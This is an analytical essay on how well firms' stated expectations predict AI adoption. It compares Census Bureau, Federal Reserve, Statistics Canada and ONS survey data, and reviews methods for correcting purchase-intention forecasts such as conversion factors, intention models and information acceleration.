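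Sampling error alone could also create this pattern. If a survey happens to find too few current users, the gap between expected and current use will look too large. The next survey will probably find a more typical number, so growth will look too large as well. Averaging several surveys reduces this problem, but the first two forecasts in the table start from single surveys.

Large firms provide some further evidence that expectations can be a better guide than the latest trend. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling among large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a version of the chart in which use among firms with at least 250 employees drops from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted a further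 decline.

ITPro noted that the share of all firms expecting to use AI had risen from 9.2 percent at the end of 2024 to 13.7 percent. Use did continue to grow among the largest firms, from around 30 percent in early 2026 to 40.7 percent in October under the broader question. The expectations cover firms of all sizes, so this comparison doesn't directly test what large firms predicted about themselves.

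Expected use has been a fairly good guide to whether adoption would keep growing. The claim that it leads actual use by six months rests on one turning point, whose date is disputed.

### What the new wording changed

In November 2025 the Census Bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions" in both AI questions. Measured use rose from about 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in the first survey with the new wording. This increase overstates the growth in actual use, because many firms were already using AI for work that they did not regard as production.

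Firms' reported uses of AI support this explanation. Bonney and colleagues found that, of the businesses using AI in the winter of 2025–26, 52 percent used it for sales and marketing, 45 percent for strategy and business development, and 41 percent for information technology. Production was among the least common uses, so the old question left out much of what firms do with AI.

No single conversion factor can join the two series. In Allen's comparison, the new wording raised reported use by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. To convert the old figures properly, a forecaster would need the same firms to answer the old and new questions at the same time.

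The break also leaves half a year of forecasts without an outcome to check them against. The last survey with the old wording closed on 5 October 2025, and a government shutdown then stopped the survey until 17 November. Forecasts that firms made between early April and early October 2025 were for dates that fell either during the shutdown or after the wording changed. In September 2025, for example, about 14 percent of firms expected to be using AI in production six months later. In March 2026, about 19 percent were using it in some business function. The two questions measure different things, so the five-point difference does not show that firms were too cautious.

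The change in wording also complicates comparisons of accuracy before and after it. In the autumn of 2025, expected use was about 40 percent higher than current use under the old wording, and a few weeks later it was about 20 percent higher under the new wording. Firms that already use AI can meet their forecasts simply by continuing, and the broader question counts many more firms as current users. Forecasts may therefore have become more accurate partly because the question became easier, even if firms learned nothing. Highfill and Samuels' evidence of learning includes forecasts from both before and after the change.

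The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. The bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" and gives different examples, including SI for writing code and for setting prices. Willison hoped that the reference to the old name would prevent confusion, and the first results show no obvious break. National use was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent, though normal variation between surveys could hide a small effect. The change matters for scoring because expectations from late April 2026 onwards concern "AI", while their outcomes concern "SI".

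### What the totals hide about individual firms

Bonney and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the best view of the individual firms behind the national totals, because it shows how their answers about current and future AI use combine. The table gives each combination as a percentage of all firms between September 2023 and February 2024. The paper's other percentages were used to calculate the shares for current users who were unsure about future use and for firms that were unsure about current use but expected to use AI.

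| Answer about the next six months | Uses AI now | Doesn't use AI now | Doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to use AI | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Doesn't expect to use AI | 0.7% | 67.4% | 2.5% | 70.6% |
| Doesn't know | 0.9% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 22.9% |
| Total | 5.0% | 84.2% | 10.8% | 100% |

Just over half of the firms that expected to use AI were already using it. The expected increase from 5.0 to 6.5 percent combined a gain of 3.1 points from firms not known to be using AI with a loss of 1.6 points from current users that expected to stop or didn't know whether they would continue. About one current user in seven expected to stop. An analyst who assumed that nobody would stop, as the wording of the Dallas Fed's survey requires, would have forecast 8.1 percent instead of 6.5.

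These answers all come from one point in time, so they show what firms expected but not whether they followed through. The later totals are consistent with a very wide range of follow-through rates among firms that planned to start using AI. About 5.7 percent of firms used AI in September 2024. If every existing user that expected to continue did so, those firms account for 3.4 percentage points of that total. The other 2.3 points could all have come from the 2.8 percent of firms that planned to start, in which case 82 percent of them followed through. It is also possible that none of them started, if only 2.5 percent of the firms that had not said they expected to use AI were using it by then.

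The way firms that answered "do not know" are counted can also change the forecast. The bureau normally keeps them in the total, so they lower expected use as much as firms that say no. For February 2024, this gives current use of 5.4 percent and expected use of 6.6 percent. When Bonney and colleagues left these firms out, the figures became 6.0 and 8.6 percent. The expected increase more than doubled, because more respondents were unsure about the future than about the present.

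Leaving out the unsure firms would have made the forecast, which was already poor, less accurate. If their share stayed at about 11 percent, actual use in September 2024 would have been about 6.4 percent by this method, 2.2 percentage points below the forecast. Many of these firms may have been unsure only because the wrong person filled in the form. When the bureau tested the questions, some respondents worked in accounting and did not know about their company's technical plans. Firms that didn't know whether they used AI but expected to use it in future averaged 150 employees, compared with 34 for current users.

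The Census Bureau could run a much better test by linking each firm's answer to the one it gives 24 weeks later, just short of six months. It could then calculate separate follow-through rates for firms that planned to start using AI, firms that planned to continue and firms that didn't know. These rates would still cover only firms that keep responding, and being asked about AI every 12 weeks may lead some of them to try it.

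### Three years of data, but few separate tests

More than fifty BTOS surveys contain a forecast whose outcome the bureau later measured with the same or nearly the same wording, but these forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests because they overlap. Consecutive surveys are only two weeks apart, so their six-month forecasts share 24 of their 26 weeks. A new model that suddenly makes AI more useful can therefore make a dozen forecasts wrong at once.

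Far fewer of the forecasts cover separate periods. The old wording lasted a little over two years, enough for four half-years that don't overlap. The broader wording has lasted one year, which adds two more, and the second of these ended after the change to "Super Intelligence". Six tests are few, and they did not all take place under the same conditions.

The survey beat the no-change forecast in four of the five cases scored above. The last two cases overlap by about half, and leaving out the last one gives three out of four. If each comparison were a coin toss, the survey would still win at least three out of four 31 percent of the time.

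The learning curve is even harder to establish, because it divides the same short record into three phases. Firms' errors may instead have changed direction as AI use slowed down and sped up. The low expectations of early 2026 fit this explanation better than steady learning, which should have kept the errors small.

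## Executives, workers and households on AI: longer horizons and other measures

A forecast that exactly matched the Census Bureau's later figures would still be far from the results of most other surveys of AI use. The bureau found that about 18 percent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 69 percent in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The next table gives American figures that Allen compares.

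| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Whoever fills in the firm's form | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Mostly senior managers | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Mostly senior managers | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |

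A forecaster who wrote at the time that half of American businesses would use AI by 2028 could have been predicting something several years away or something that had already happened.

### Why the measures disagree

The Atlanta Fed's survey is the American part of *Firm Data on AI*. Like the British and German surveys, it weights each firm by its number of employees, so its results measure the share of employees who work at firms that use AI. This raises the figures because large firms use AI more. But weighting can explain only a small part of the gap. In the Census Bureau's data, about 30 percent of the largest firms used AI in early 2026, so weighting by employees could hardly have raised the bureau's 18 percent figure much above 30.

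The definition of AI also differs. The executives chose from a list that included text generation, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and a firm counted as a user if it used any of them. A list reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget and includes some they might not call AI.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) offers firms almost the same list, so its data can be used to check how much the list matters. According to ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), 25 percent of businesses used AI in late December 2025, as did 44 percent of those with at least 250 employees. The executive survey found 71 percent in the UK that winter. Neither the list nor the weighting can explain the difference. ONS leaves out finance and insurance, where AI use is high, but that omission could explain only a little of the difference.

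More than 90 percent of respondents to the British executive survey hold senior positions, and they probably know more about their firm's use of AI than someone in the accounts department. They may also have a lower threshold for saying that the firm uses it. Executives who agree to join a central bank's panel may run firms that adopt technology early, although the panels' mix of industries resembles that of the wider economy.

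An earlier version of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues contrasts McKinsey's estimate that 88 percent of organisations use AI with a Census Bureau estimate of about 9 percent. It notes that McKinsey ran a paid internet survey, in which some respondents may only pretend to be executives, while the Census Bureau's respondents are typically not executives. But the Census Bureau figure dates from early 2024 and McKinsey's from 2025, so some of the gap is real growth in AI use.

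Workers' answers suggest that the Census figure misses a lot of use. If 41 percent of workers use generative AI in their jobs, at least 41 percent work somewhere that someone uses it. The Census Bureau's estimate would probably be lower than that even if firms were weighted by their number of employees. Many firms must therefore not know what their employees do with AI, or not count it as use by the business.

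Surveys in Britain and Canada also show higher AI use among workers than among businesses. In mid-2026, 55 percent of British workers used AI for work or education, while 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used it, according to the ONS. HCAMag's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year* reports that 30 percent of Canadian workers used generative AI at work in July 2025. Only 12.2 percent of Canadian businesses had reported using any AI that spring. A forecast therefore has to specify which survey and question it is predicting, and for what date.

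### What executives expect within three years

In *Firm Data on AI*, 75 percent of firms expected to use some form of AI within the next three years, only six percentage points more than were already using it. This forecast is probably too low. In the UK, the only one of the four countries with an earlier survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent between early 2025 and the following winter. Growth at even half that pace would take the four-country average past 75 percent within about a year. The forecast period runs until the end of 2028, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

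The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. This is a rough estimate, because the executives chose from ranges of hours and Yotzov and colleagues assigned a single value to each range. Twenty-eight percent did not use AI, 41 percent used it for up to an hour (counted as half an hour), 24 percent for one to five hours (counted as three) and 7 percent for more than five hours (counted as seven and a half).

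Executives reported that AI had had little effect on their firms so far. More than 90 percent saw no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89 percent saw none on sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average and reduce employment by 0.7 percent.

A minority of firms accounts for these averages, since 63 percent of executives expected no effect on employment. The averages also depend on how the researchers converted answers into numbers. Eight percent of firms expected AI to cut their workforce by more than 5 percent, and the researchers counted each of these cuts as 7.5 percent. If firms expecting a large change, up or down, meant 15 percent instead, the expected fall in employment would grow from 0.7 to roughly 1.2 percent.

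About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions in December 2025. On average, they expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, while American executives expected it to reduce employment by 1.2 percent. The workers also expected a smaller gain in productivity, 0.9 percent compared with the executives' 2.3 percent.

One reason to trust the executives more is that an executive who expects fewer jobs is partly describing a plan, while an employee is guessing what someone else will decide. British executives also expected about two-thirds of the reduction in jobs to come from hiring fewer people, which existing employees might hardly notice.

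However, the executives' expectations changed quickly. In early 2025 the British panel expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8 percent over three years, and less than a year later it expected 1.4 percent. Sheeran and Webb found that people are much more likely to act on stable intentions, and a planned reduction that nearly doubles within a year is not stable. The forecast will also be difficult to check, because a firm's employment depends on much besides AI. Researchers can ask the same executives in 2028 what AI did, but they would be comparing one estimate with another.

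### Chief financial officers and their past forecasts

One forecast by executives, made a year ahead, will soon be easier to check. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. The study's *Internet Appendix* (2026) reports that 58.5 percent of the firms had invested in AI in 2025 and 85.4 percent expected to do so in 2026.

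For the share of firms investing in AI to reach 85.4 percent, about two-thirds of those that had not invested would have to start within a year, even if no other firm stopped. Yet 42 percent of the firms that hadn't invested considered the technology too immature, and 36 percent said their workforce wasn't trained to use it. Part of the increase may come from a difference between the questions. For 2025 the researchers counted firms that answered yes when asked whether they had invested in AI, and for 2026 they counted any firm that expected to spend more than zero dollars. A manager who pays for a few chatbot subscriptions might not call that an investment but would still include the cost in next year's expected spending.

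The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm expected to spend $300,000. Most of the planned spending was on subscriptions, services and training. The executives' answers implied that AI would reduce American employment by about 500,000 jobs in 2026, less than 0.4 percent of the total, with larger firms making the cuts and smaller ones adding a few workers.

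Baslandze and colleagues defend these expectations by citing the panel's record on other subjects. They compared the executives' year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices, wages and unit costs with what the same companies later reported, using averages for 14 industries in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts were close to the outcomes. The panel's sales forecasts also followed sales in the whole economy reasonably well in those years, but missed the strong recovery of 2021.

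Yotzov and colleagues make a similar case with tens of thousands of forecasts by individual firms. They describe the match with outcomes as tight, but the slopes in their charts are only 0.49 for sales growth and 0.47 for employment growth. A firm that forecast sales growth ten percentage points higher than another firm's grew about five points faster on average. The forecasts were informative, but firms that expected unusual growth or decline usually ended up closer to the average than they predicted.

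This record is relevant to AI budgets for the coming year, because chief financial officers help set those budgets and are used to buying software. The record is less relevant to AI's effects on jobs and productivity, for three reasons. First, executives have decades of data on sales and wages to base a forecast on, but hardly any experience of how AI changes a workforce. Second, wage and price growth tend to change slowly, so a forecast that growth would stay the same might have done well too, and the appendix doesn't test one. Third, the panel's clearest miss came when the economy changed abruptly, and forecasters mainly need the survey for changes of that kind.

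### Expectations that have come due

Several other surveys have asked firms about future AI use and later measured it. The New York Fed has surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey every August since 2024. In the first survey, 25 percent of service firms had used AI in the past six months and 32 percent planned to in the next six, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI and the Labor Market* (2024). The bank did not repeat the question six months later, so the table below estimates each outcome as the midpoint between the usage rates from one August and the next. The later rates come from Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

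The Canadian forecasts come from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2024) and its 2025 successor of the same title. The latest outcome comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The Texas forecast is the sum of current users and planners in the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026).

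| Survey and date | Horizon | Use at the time | Expected use | Later use | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York services, August 2024 | 6 months | 25% | 32% | About 32.5% | About 0 |
| New York manufacturing, August 2024 | 6 months | 16% | 16% | About 21% | About −5 points |
| New York services, August 2025 | 6 months | 40% | 44% | About 50.5% | About −6.5 points |
| New York manufacturing, August 2025 | 6 months | 26% | About 33% | About 38.5% | About −5.5 points |
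| Canada, mid-2024 | 12 months | 6.1% | 10.6% | 12.2% | −1.6 points |
| Canada, mid-2025 | 12 months | 12.2% | 14.5% | 19.2% | −4.7 points |
| Texas services, April 2024 | 12 months | 41.4% | 58.2% | 62.2% | −4.0 points |
| Texas manufacturing, April 2024 | 12 months | 28.2% | 43.5% | 49.4% | −5.9 points |
| Texas services, May 2025 | 12 months | 62.2% | 80.9% | 69.2% | +11.7 points |
| Texas manufacturing, May 2025 | 12 months | 49.4% | 70.2% | 56.8% | +13.4 points |

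Seven of the ten forecasts were too low, one was about right, and the two latest Texan forecasts were far too high. The forecasts overlap in time, so they are not ten independent tests.

The New York comparison is approximate because AI use may not have grown evenly between surveys. The question also changed after 2024, from whether firms used AI to help produce goods or services to whether they used it in business processes, which probably added some users to the 2025 count. But the forecasts from August 2025 were also too low, and they could have been right only if roughly 70 to 80 percent of the following year's growth had come in the second half of that year.

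Canadian firms twice underestimated growth in AI use. In mid-2025 they predicted an increase of 2.3 percentage points, and the actual increase was 7. Their forecast was more accurate than assuming no change, with a skill score of 0.33, but repeating the previous year's growth would have given 18.3 percent, less than a point from the outcome. The true errors may be larger than the table shows, because the outcomes cover the 12 months to spring and miss the last few months of each forecast period, when use was probably still rising.

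The Canadian error also depends on what firms meant by planning to use AI. Statistics Canada notes that the answers may include firms already using AI as well as firms that planned to adopt it. But *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, a study by Li and Liu that the same agency published, describes the 14.5 percent as additional to the 12.2 percent using AI in 2025. That reading gives a forecast of 26.7 percent, 7.5 points too high instead of 4.7 points too low.

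Figures for single industries count against the additive reading. In information and cultural industries, 35.6 percent of firms used AI in spring 2025, and that summer 38.6 percent planned to use it. Adding the two gives a forecast of 74 percent, but actual use in spring 2026 was 42.3 percent. The other reading, that the planned figure includes current users, isn't quite right either, because in professional services 31.7 percent of firms already used AI but only 26.3 percent planned to use it. Unless chance differences between the samples explain this, some users must have thought the question was about new projects and answered no.

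Many Canadian firms also didn't know whether they would adopt AI (17.6 percent in 2024 and 18.9 percent in 2025). Assuming that these firms would adopt it at the rate the others planned to gives forecasts of 12.9 and 17.9 percent, closer to the outcomes in both years. This correction isn't dependable, though, because leaving out the unsure firms made the forecast worse in the Census Bureau's early data.

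Texas firms underestimated their adoption of AI in one year and overestimated it in the next. In the year from April 2024, the increase in the share of service firms using AI was 124 percent of what firms had planned. The following year it was only 37 percent. The figures for manufacturers were 139 and 36 percent, though only 74 manufacturers answered in May 2026. Perhaps the firms that could easily use AI had adopted it by 2025, and those still planning to found it difficult. This would fit the earlier suggestion that AI remains a really new product for late adopters. Adjusting the second year's plans by the first year's ratio would have made the forecast worse.

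Part of the Texan error comes from assuming that no firm stops using AI. In the New York Fed's first survey, only about three-quarters of recent users planned to use AI in the next six months.

British businesses' plans to adopt AI look much too optimistic if they came from firms that did not yet use it. In late December 2025, 25 percent of businesses used AI and 15 percent planned to adopt some form of it within three months. The ONS reports that by June 2026, 28 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees and 35 percent of larger firms used AI. The rate for all firms must lie between those figures, probably close to 28 percent because most firms are small. Use therefore rose by at least 3 points, and probably not much more, in twice the planned time. However, firms that already used AI could also have reported plans to adopt it if they intended to add a second tool.

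### What firms expected to do about their workers

The New York Fed also asked service firms how AI would affect their workforce. The percentages for expectations refer to firms that planned to use AI, and those for outcomes refer to firms that had used it.

| Service firms | Expected in August 2024 | Reported in August 2025 | Expected in August 2025 | Reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
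| Lay off workers | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hire more workers | 19% | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Hire fewer workers | Not asked | 12% | Nearly 25% | 15% |
| Retrain workers | 53% | Just over a third | Nearly half | Just over a third |

The expectations were for the six months after each survey, but the outcomes cover the following six months, so some firms may have carried out their plans before the period the outcomes cover. Even so, firms expected to make changes more often than they later reported making them, except possibly for hiring more workers in 2025. The relative difference was largest for layoffs in both years.

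The same survey therefore underestimated how many firms would use AI and overestimated how many would change their workforce because of it. The simplest explanation is that starting to use AI takes little effort, while a layoff or a training programme takes planning that firms can postpone. Sheeran and Webb describe this pattern for plans with several steps. The pattern is also a reason to doubt executives' three-year employment forecasts, which likewise predicted large effects after executives had reported almost none.

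### Use that begins without a decision

Firms can start using AI without planning to when a supplier adds it to software they already have. In the Dallas Fed's May 2026 survey, a personal services company said it used AI because AI was being integrated into its point-of-sale system. A lender said that much of its AI came through vendors and that employees were "just beginning to realize that fact". A real estate company expected to use AI for accounting one day but was in no hurry, because it thought its software suppliers would work it out.

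The first of these companies could truthfully have said a year earlier that it had no plans to use AI. A supplier's update raises adoption among companies that did not plan to use AI without changing the share that did, and a single update can turn thousands of customers into users at once. The supplier would be a better source than its customers for the date when this happens.

In *AI Adoption Research*, a 2026 study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 59 percent of organisations asked about their AI investment plans intended to embed AI in existing tools or systems, and 65 percent intended to buy ready-made applications. Firms can report such plans in a survey, but a firm that will get AI only by accepting its next software update has no plan to report.

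Built-in AI also makes adoption hard to measure, since firms may not notice it. Most email services include a spam filter, but when an earlier ONS question listed spam filters as an example of AI, only 11 percent of businesses said they used one, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest ONS data shows that 10% of UK businesses plan to adopt AI*. Without spam filters, the share of businesses reporting any AI would have been much lower than 16 percent. Measured adoption can therefore lag behind actual use and then rise when people learn that a familiar tool counts as AI.

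Employees can also start using AI before their managers decide anything. In August 2024, about half of the New York service firms that used AI, and nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers that did, relied on a free service such as ChatGPT. Managers don't need to approve a budget for a free service, so the firm may have no plan to report.

### How much adopters use AI

Because AI is easy to start using, many firms that count as adopters use very little of it. The Bank of Canada asked 314 firms how much they used AI in producing goods or services. Chawla and Arnburg (2026) report in *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* that 8 percent described their use as significant, 21 percent as moderate, and 29 percent as very infrequent or experimental. The adoption rate in this survey is therefore 8, 29 or 58 percent, depending on how much use a forecaster requires to count a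 firm as an adopter.

Surveys elsewhere found similarly shallow use in 2026.

| Survey | Measure of depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York services, August | Median share of workers using AI, at firms that use it | 17% |
| New York manufacturing, August | Median share of workers using AI, at firms that use it | 7% |
| Texas services, May | AI-using firms where many employees use it regularly | 22.7% |
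| Texas manufacturing, May | AI-using firms where many employees use it regularly | 15% |
| UK, ten or more employees, June | AI-using firms that use it extensively | 10% |
| UK, ten or more employees, June | AI-using firms where over half the employees use it in their daily work | 15% |

In Texas, 69.2 percent of service firms used AI, but only about 16 percent of all service firms had many employees who used it regularly. A quarter of the firms using AI were still testing it.

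Depth of use can also grow at a different rate from adoption. The share of British firms with ten or more employees that used AI almost tripled between September 2023 and June 2026, but the average number of types of AI technology used by each of these AI-using firms rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. ONS warns that this is an imperfect measure of intensity, since a firm can use one technology for almost everything. New adopters tend to start with a single tool, so they may also have held the average down while older users expanded their use.

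All these figures are self-reported. Payment records would show whether a company bought an AI service, even if the person answering the survey didn't know about it, but they would miss free tools and AI included in the price of other software. Liberty Street Economics reports that in August 2025, about half of the service firms using AI in the New York Fed's data paid for it, so payment records would have shown AI use at about 20 percent of service firms, compared with 40 percent in the survey.

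The choice of measure affects measured growth even more than the measured level of adoption. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of New York manufacturers using AI rose from 16 to 26 percent. The share of those users who paid for AI rose from 7 to 46 percent, which means that paying users grew from about 1 percent of all manufacturers to about 12 percent. In 2024, manufacturers had expected no growth in AI use. A forecast of use based on that expectation would have had a moderate error, but a company relying on it to forecast AI subscription sales would have missed a roughly tenfold increase in the share of manufacturers paying for AI.

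## Ways to correct stated expectations, with a worked AI forecast

Once forecasters have chosen a measure of adoption, they can correct a survey using what people did after the previous survey. The simplest corrections multiply each answer by a number. More complex methods model the reasons people don't follow through, or change what respondents know before they answer.

### Conversion factors

A conversion factor is the proportion of people with a certain answer who went on to buy the product. The forecast adds up all the answers, weighting each by its factor:

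*A* = *p*₁·*w*₁ + *p*₂·*w*₂ + … + *p*ₙ·*w*ₙ

Here *A* is the forecast adoption rate, each *p* is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, and each *w* is that answer's factor from an earlier survey. With two answers, the formula is Juster's identity with past purchase rates. A five-point scale from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy" needs five factors. In 1989, Jamieson and Bass compared several ways of making this adjustment for new products.

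Data from Sun and Morwitz show how the factors work. The data cover 1,105 households that said in January 1987 whether they would buy a personal computer, and later surveys recorded whether they did.

| Answer | Households | Bought within a year | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will buy within 6 months | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Will buy in 7 to 12 months | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| Won't buy within a year | 855 | 13 | 1.5% |

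Suppose 1,000 similar households answer the same question a year later. If 100 plan to buy within six months, 200 plan to buy in the six months after that and 700 have no plans, the forecast is 72 + 76 + 11 = 159 buyers. That is about half as many as the 300 who said they would buy.

The method requires no theory of why people fail to follow through, but rates from one survey may not apply to another time or population. In late 1989, 95 of 1,000 households in Sun and Morwitz's car data planned to buy a car within a year. In Juster's 1958 study, 56.6 percent of households with definite plans bought a car within six months, as did 15.8 percent of the rest. Applying those two rates to the 1989 households gives 197 buyers, but only 51 bought a car in the whole year. Juster's households were richer, and the studies may have counted purchases differently. Nearly all of the error comes from the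 rate for households without plans to buy, which was 15.8 percent in Juster's study and 1 percent in Sun and Morwitz's data. Analysts who adjust only the "definitely will" answers can therefore miss the larger source of error.

### Statistical models

Morrison's model from 1979 separates several errors that a conversion factor combines. As Sun and Morwitz describe it, the model allows for imperfect answers, for intentions that change after the survey, and for outside events. For answers on a scale from 0 to 1, a simplified version is:

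Purchase probability = *m* + (1 − *c*)·*h*·(*x* − *m*) − *b*

- *x* is the respondent's answer and *m* is the average answer.
- *h* is the reliability of the answers, which is 1 if they match true intentions perfectly.
- *c* is the share of respondents whose intentions change before they buy. The model gives each of them a new intention at random from the same distribution.
- *b* is a constant adjustment for everything that makes purchases differ from intentions on average.

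Suppose the average answer *m* is 0.3, reliability is 0.8, a quarter of respondents change their minds and *b* is 0.1. The predicted probability is then 0.56 for someone who answered 0.9 and 0.08 for someone who answered 0.1. Imperfect reliability and changes of mind pull individual predictions towards the average, but they leave the average prediction at *m* − *b*. To forecast total adoption, an analyst therefore mainly needs *b*, which must be estimated from purchase data.

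Sun and Morwitz's model predicts each household's purchases from its survey answer and characteristics such as income and occupation. It has a separate parameter for each of the three sources of error they identified.

| What the parameter corrects | Estimate for cars | Estimate for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated intentions | 4.8% chance of overstating | 3.9% chance for the first six months, 13.3% for the next six |
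| Changed circumstances | No data | Buying a car or changing housing slightly reduced computer purchases |
| Obstacles between intention and purchase | Correlation of 0.74 | Correlation of 0.54 |

The model also lets intentions affect purchases more or less strongly than expected, in case answering the survey changed people's behaviour.

Sun and Morwitz estimated the model on one sample and used it to predict purchases in another sample a year later. Of the 82 households that planned to buy a computer within six months, the model predicted that 53 would do so, 9 would buy later in the year and 20 would not buy. The actual numbers were 51, 8 and 23. An earlier type of model that did not use purchase data predicted 66, 5 and 11.

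The gain is much less clear for the total number of buyers. The next table adds two simple forecasts, calculated from the purchase rates in the first sample.

| Forecast | Car buyers | Computer buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who planned to buy | 95 | 250 |
| Morrison's model | 152 | 138 |
| Sun and Morwitz's model | 54 | 142 |
| The same model without past purchase data | 56 | 150 |
| Intenders multiplied by the previous ratio of buyers to intenders | 48 | 142 |
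| No change in the purchase rate | 50 | 135 |
| Actual buyers | 51 | 136 |

A single ratio was as accurate as the full model, and the no-change forecast was more accurate than both. Morrison's model came close for computers only because its underestimate of purchases by intenders offset its overestimate of purchases by non-intenders. These are only two tests, from years when purchase rates hardly changed, and Sun and Morwitz built their model to identify likely buyers. Still, this evidence gives a forecaster interested only in the total little reason to prefer the more complicated model.

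The version without purchase data is the most relevant to a new product, and it did fairly well. It assumes a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and purchases, the average that Sheppard and colleagues found. But Sun and Morwitz chose that figure after seeing that it gave the best predictions, so a forecaster working before a launch couldn't count on the same accuracy.

### What yes-or-no answers leave open

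Manski's bounds show how much all these corrections depend on past behaviour. In April 2026, at most 23 percent of American firms expected to be using AI six months later. From that figure alone, the bounds would put use in October anywhere from 11.5 to 61.5 percent, and surveying more firms wouldn't narrow the range.

Evidence about what similar respondents did can narrow the range. In the following invented survey, 25 percent of firms use AI now and 28 percent expect to use it in six months. The rates for firms that expect no change come from earlier surveys, also invented, while only Manski's limits apply to the other two groups.

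| Invented group | Share of all firms | Lowest share using AI later | Highest share using AI later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI and expect to continue | 22% | 90% | 95% |
| Don't use AI but expect to start | 6% | 50% | 100% |
| Use AI but don't expect to continue | 3% | 0% | 50% |
| Don't use AI and don't expect to start | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| All firms | 100% | 24.2% | 32.5% |

Without the earlier surveys, the range would run from 14 to 64 percent. Most of the improvement comes from knowing how many firms with no plans to use AI start using it anyway. The Census Bureau could measure that rate by linking each firm's answers over time. Asking for probabilities would also help, though Hsiao and colleagues conclude that stated intentions need a conversion scale as well.

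### Asking about several periods at once

A survey can also ask when people expect to adopt. Van Ittersum and Feinberg (2014), in *I Will … Sooner or Later*, tested a scale that asks how likely respondents are to adopt within each of several cumulative periods. For example, a respondent might give a 10 percent chance of adopting within six months, 25 percent within a year and 60 percent within two years. Subtracting each answer from the next gives a 15 percent chance of adopting in the second six months and 35 percent in the second year. Averaging respondents' answers for each cumulative period gives a forecast of how adoption will build up.

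In a two-year study of a mobile-phone technology, the scale correctly predicted whether and when people adopted in more than 80 percent of cases. It also did better than two measures based on asking about intention only once. That comparison is more informative than the hit rate, which can be high without any skill, as with the tornado forecasts.

Juster found that respondents treat a deadline partly as a guide to how sure they must be. Asking about several periods together should reduce this problem, because people can see that their chance of adopting within two years can't be lower than their chance within one. But the test covers one technology, and the scale can't give respondents information about products or prices that don't exist yet.

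### Letting people experience the product first

Urban, Weinberg and Hauser (1994), in *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products*, tried to give respondents that missing information. Their method, *information acceleration*, puts people in a simulated future market before asking what they would buy. In 1991 a carmaker used it in Los Angeles to decide whether to launch a two-seat electric car for the 1995 model year.

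The researchers interviewed 587 people who might buy a car for commuting and didn't reject the idea of an electric one. The 284 who evaluated the electric car first read invented news articles set in the future about pollution and charging stations. On a computer, they could then walk around the car, question a salesperson, read reviews and watch actors playing other customers. Finally, they drove a petrol car converted to electric power. Other participants went through a similar process for one of two petrol cars already on sale, so the researchers could measure how much the simulation inflated the answers.

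After all this, people put their chance of buying the electric car at 0.53 on average. The researchers corrected the figure in two steps:

1. They scaled each person's answer down to allow for the chances that the person gave to other cars. This reduced the average to 0.24. The same step reduced the figure for the Toyota Celica, one of the petrol cars, from 0.39 to 0.17.
2. They multiplied the result by 0.813. The method had overestimated Celica sales by 10 percent, and the news from the future had raised interest in the other petrol car by 26 percent. The carmaker's managers judged that half of this second effect, 13 percent, was exaggeration. Dividing 1 by 1.23 gives 0.813.

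The result is a purchase probability of about 0.2, but only for people who know about the car, can charge it and have visited a dealer. To forecast sales, Urban and colleagues multiplied a market of 1.2 million cars by that probability and by five other shares, such as the share of buyers who would be aware of the car. Some of the published shares are disguised, but they give first-year sales of 3,641, or 0.3 percent of the market. Errors in the seven factors compound, so if each were 10 percent too high, the forecast would be 95 percent too high.

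The carmaker delayed the launch, so nobody could compare the forecast with sales. A forecast for a new camera was within 10 percent of actual sales, but the camera was an ordinary addition to an existing range, and the researchers already knew its advertising and distribution plans. The method was also expensive, at $100,000 to $300,000 per application.

Harz, Hohenberg and Homburg (2021), in *Virtual Reality in New Product Development*, updated the approach with a virtual shop that people explored on a computer or through a headset. They tested it with 631 potential buyers of two new durable products. First-year sales differed from the forecast by 1.9 percent for one product and 20 percent for the other. The 20 percent error fell to zero when the researchers replaced planned advertising spending with what the company actually spent.

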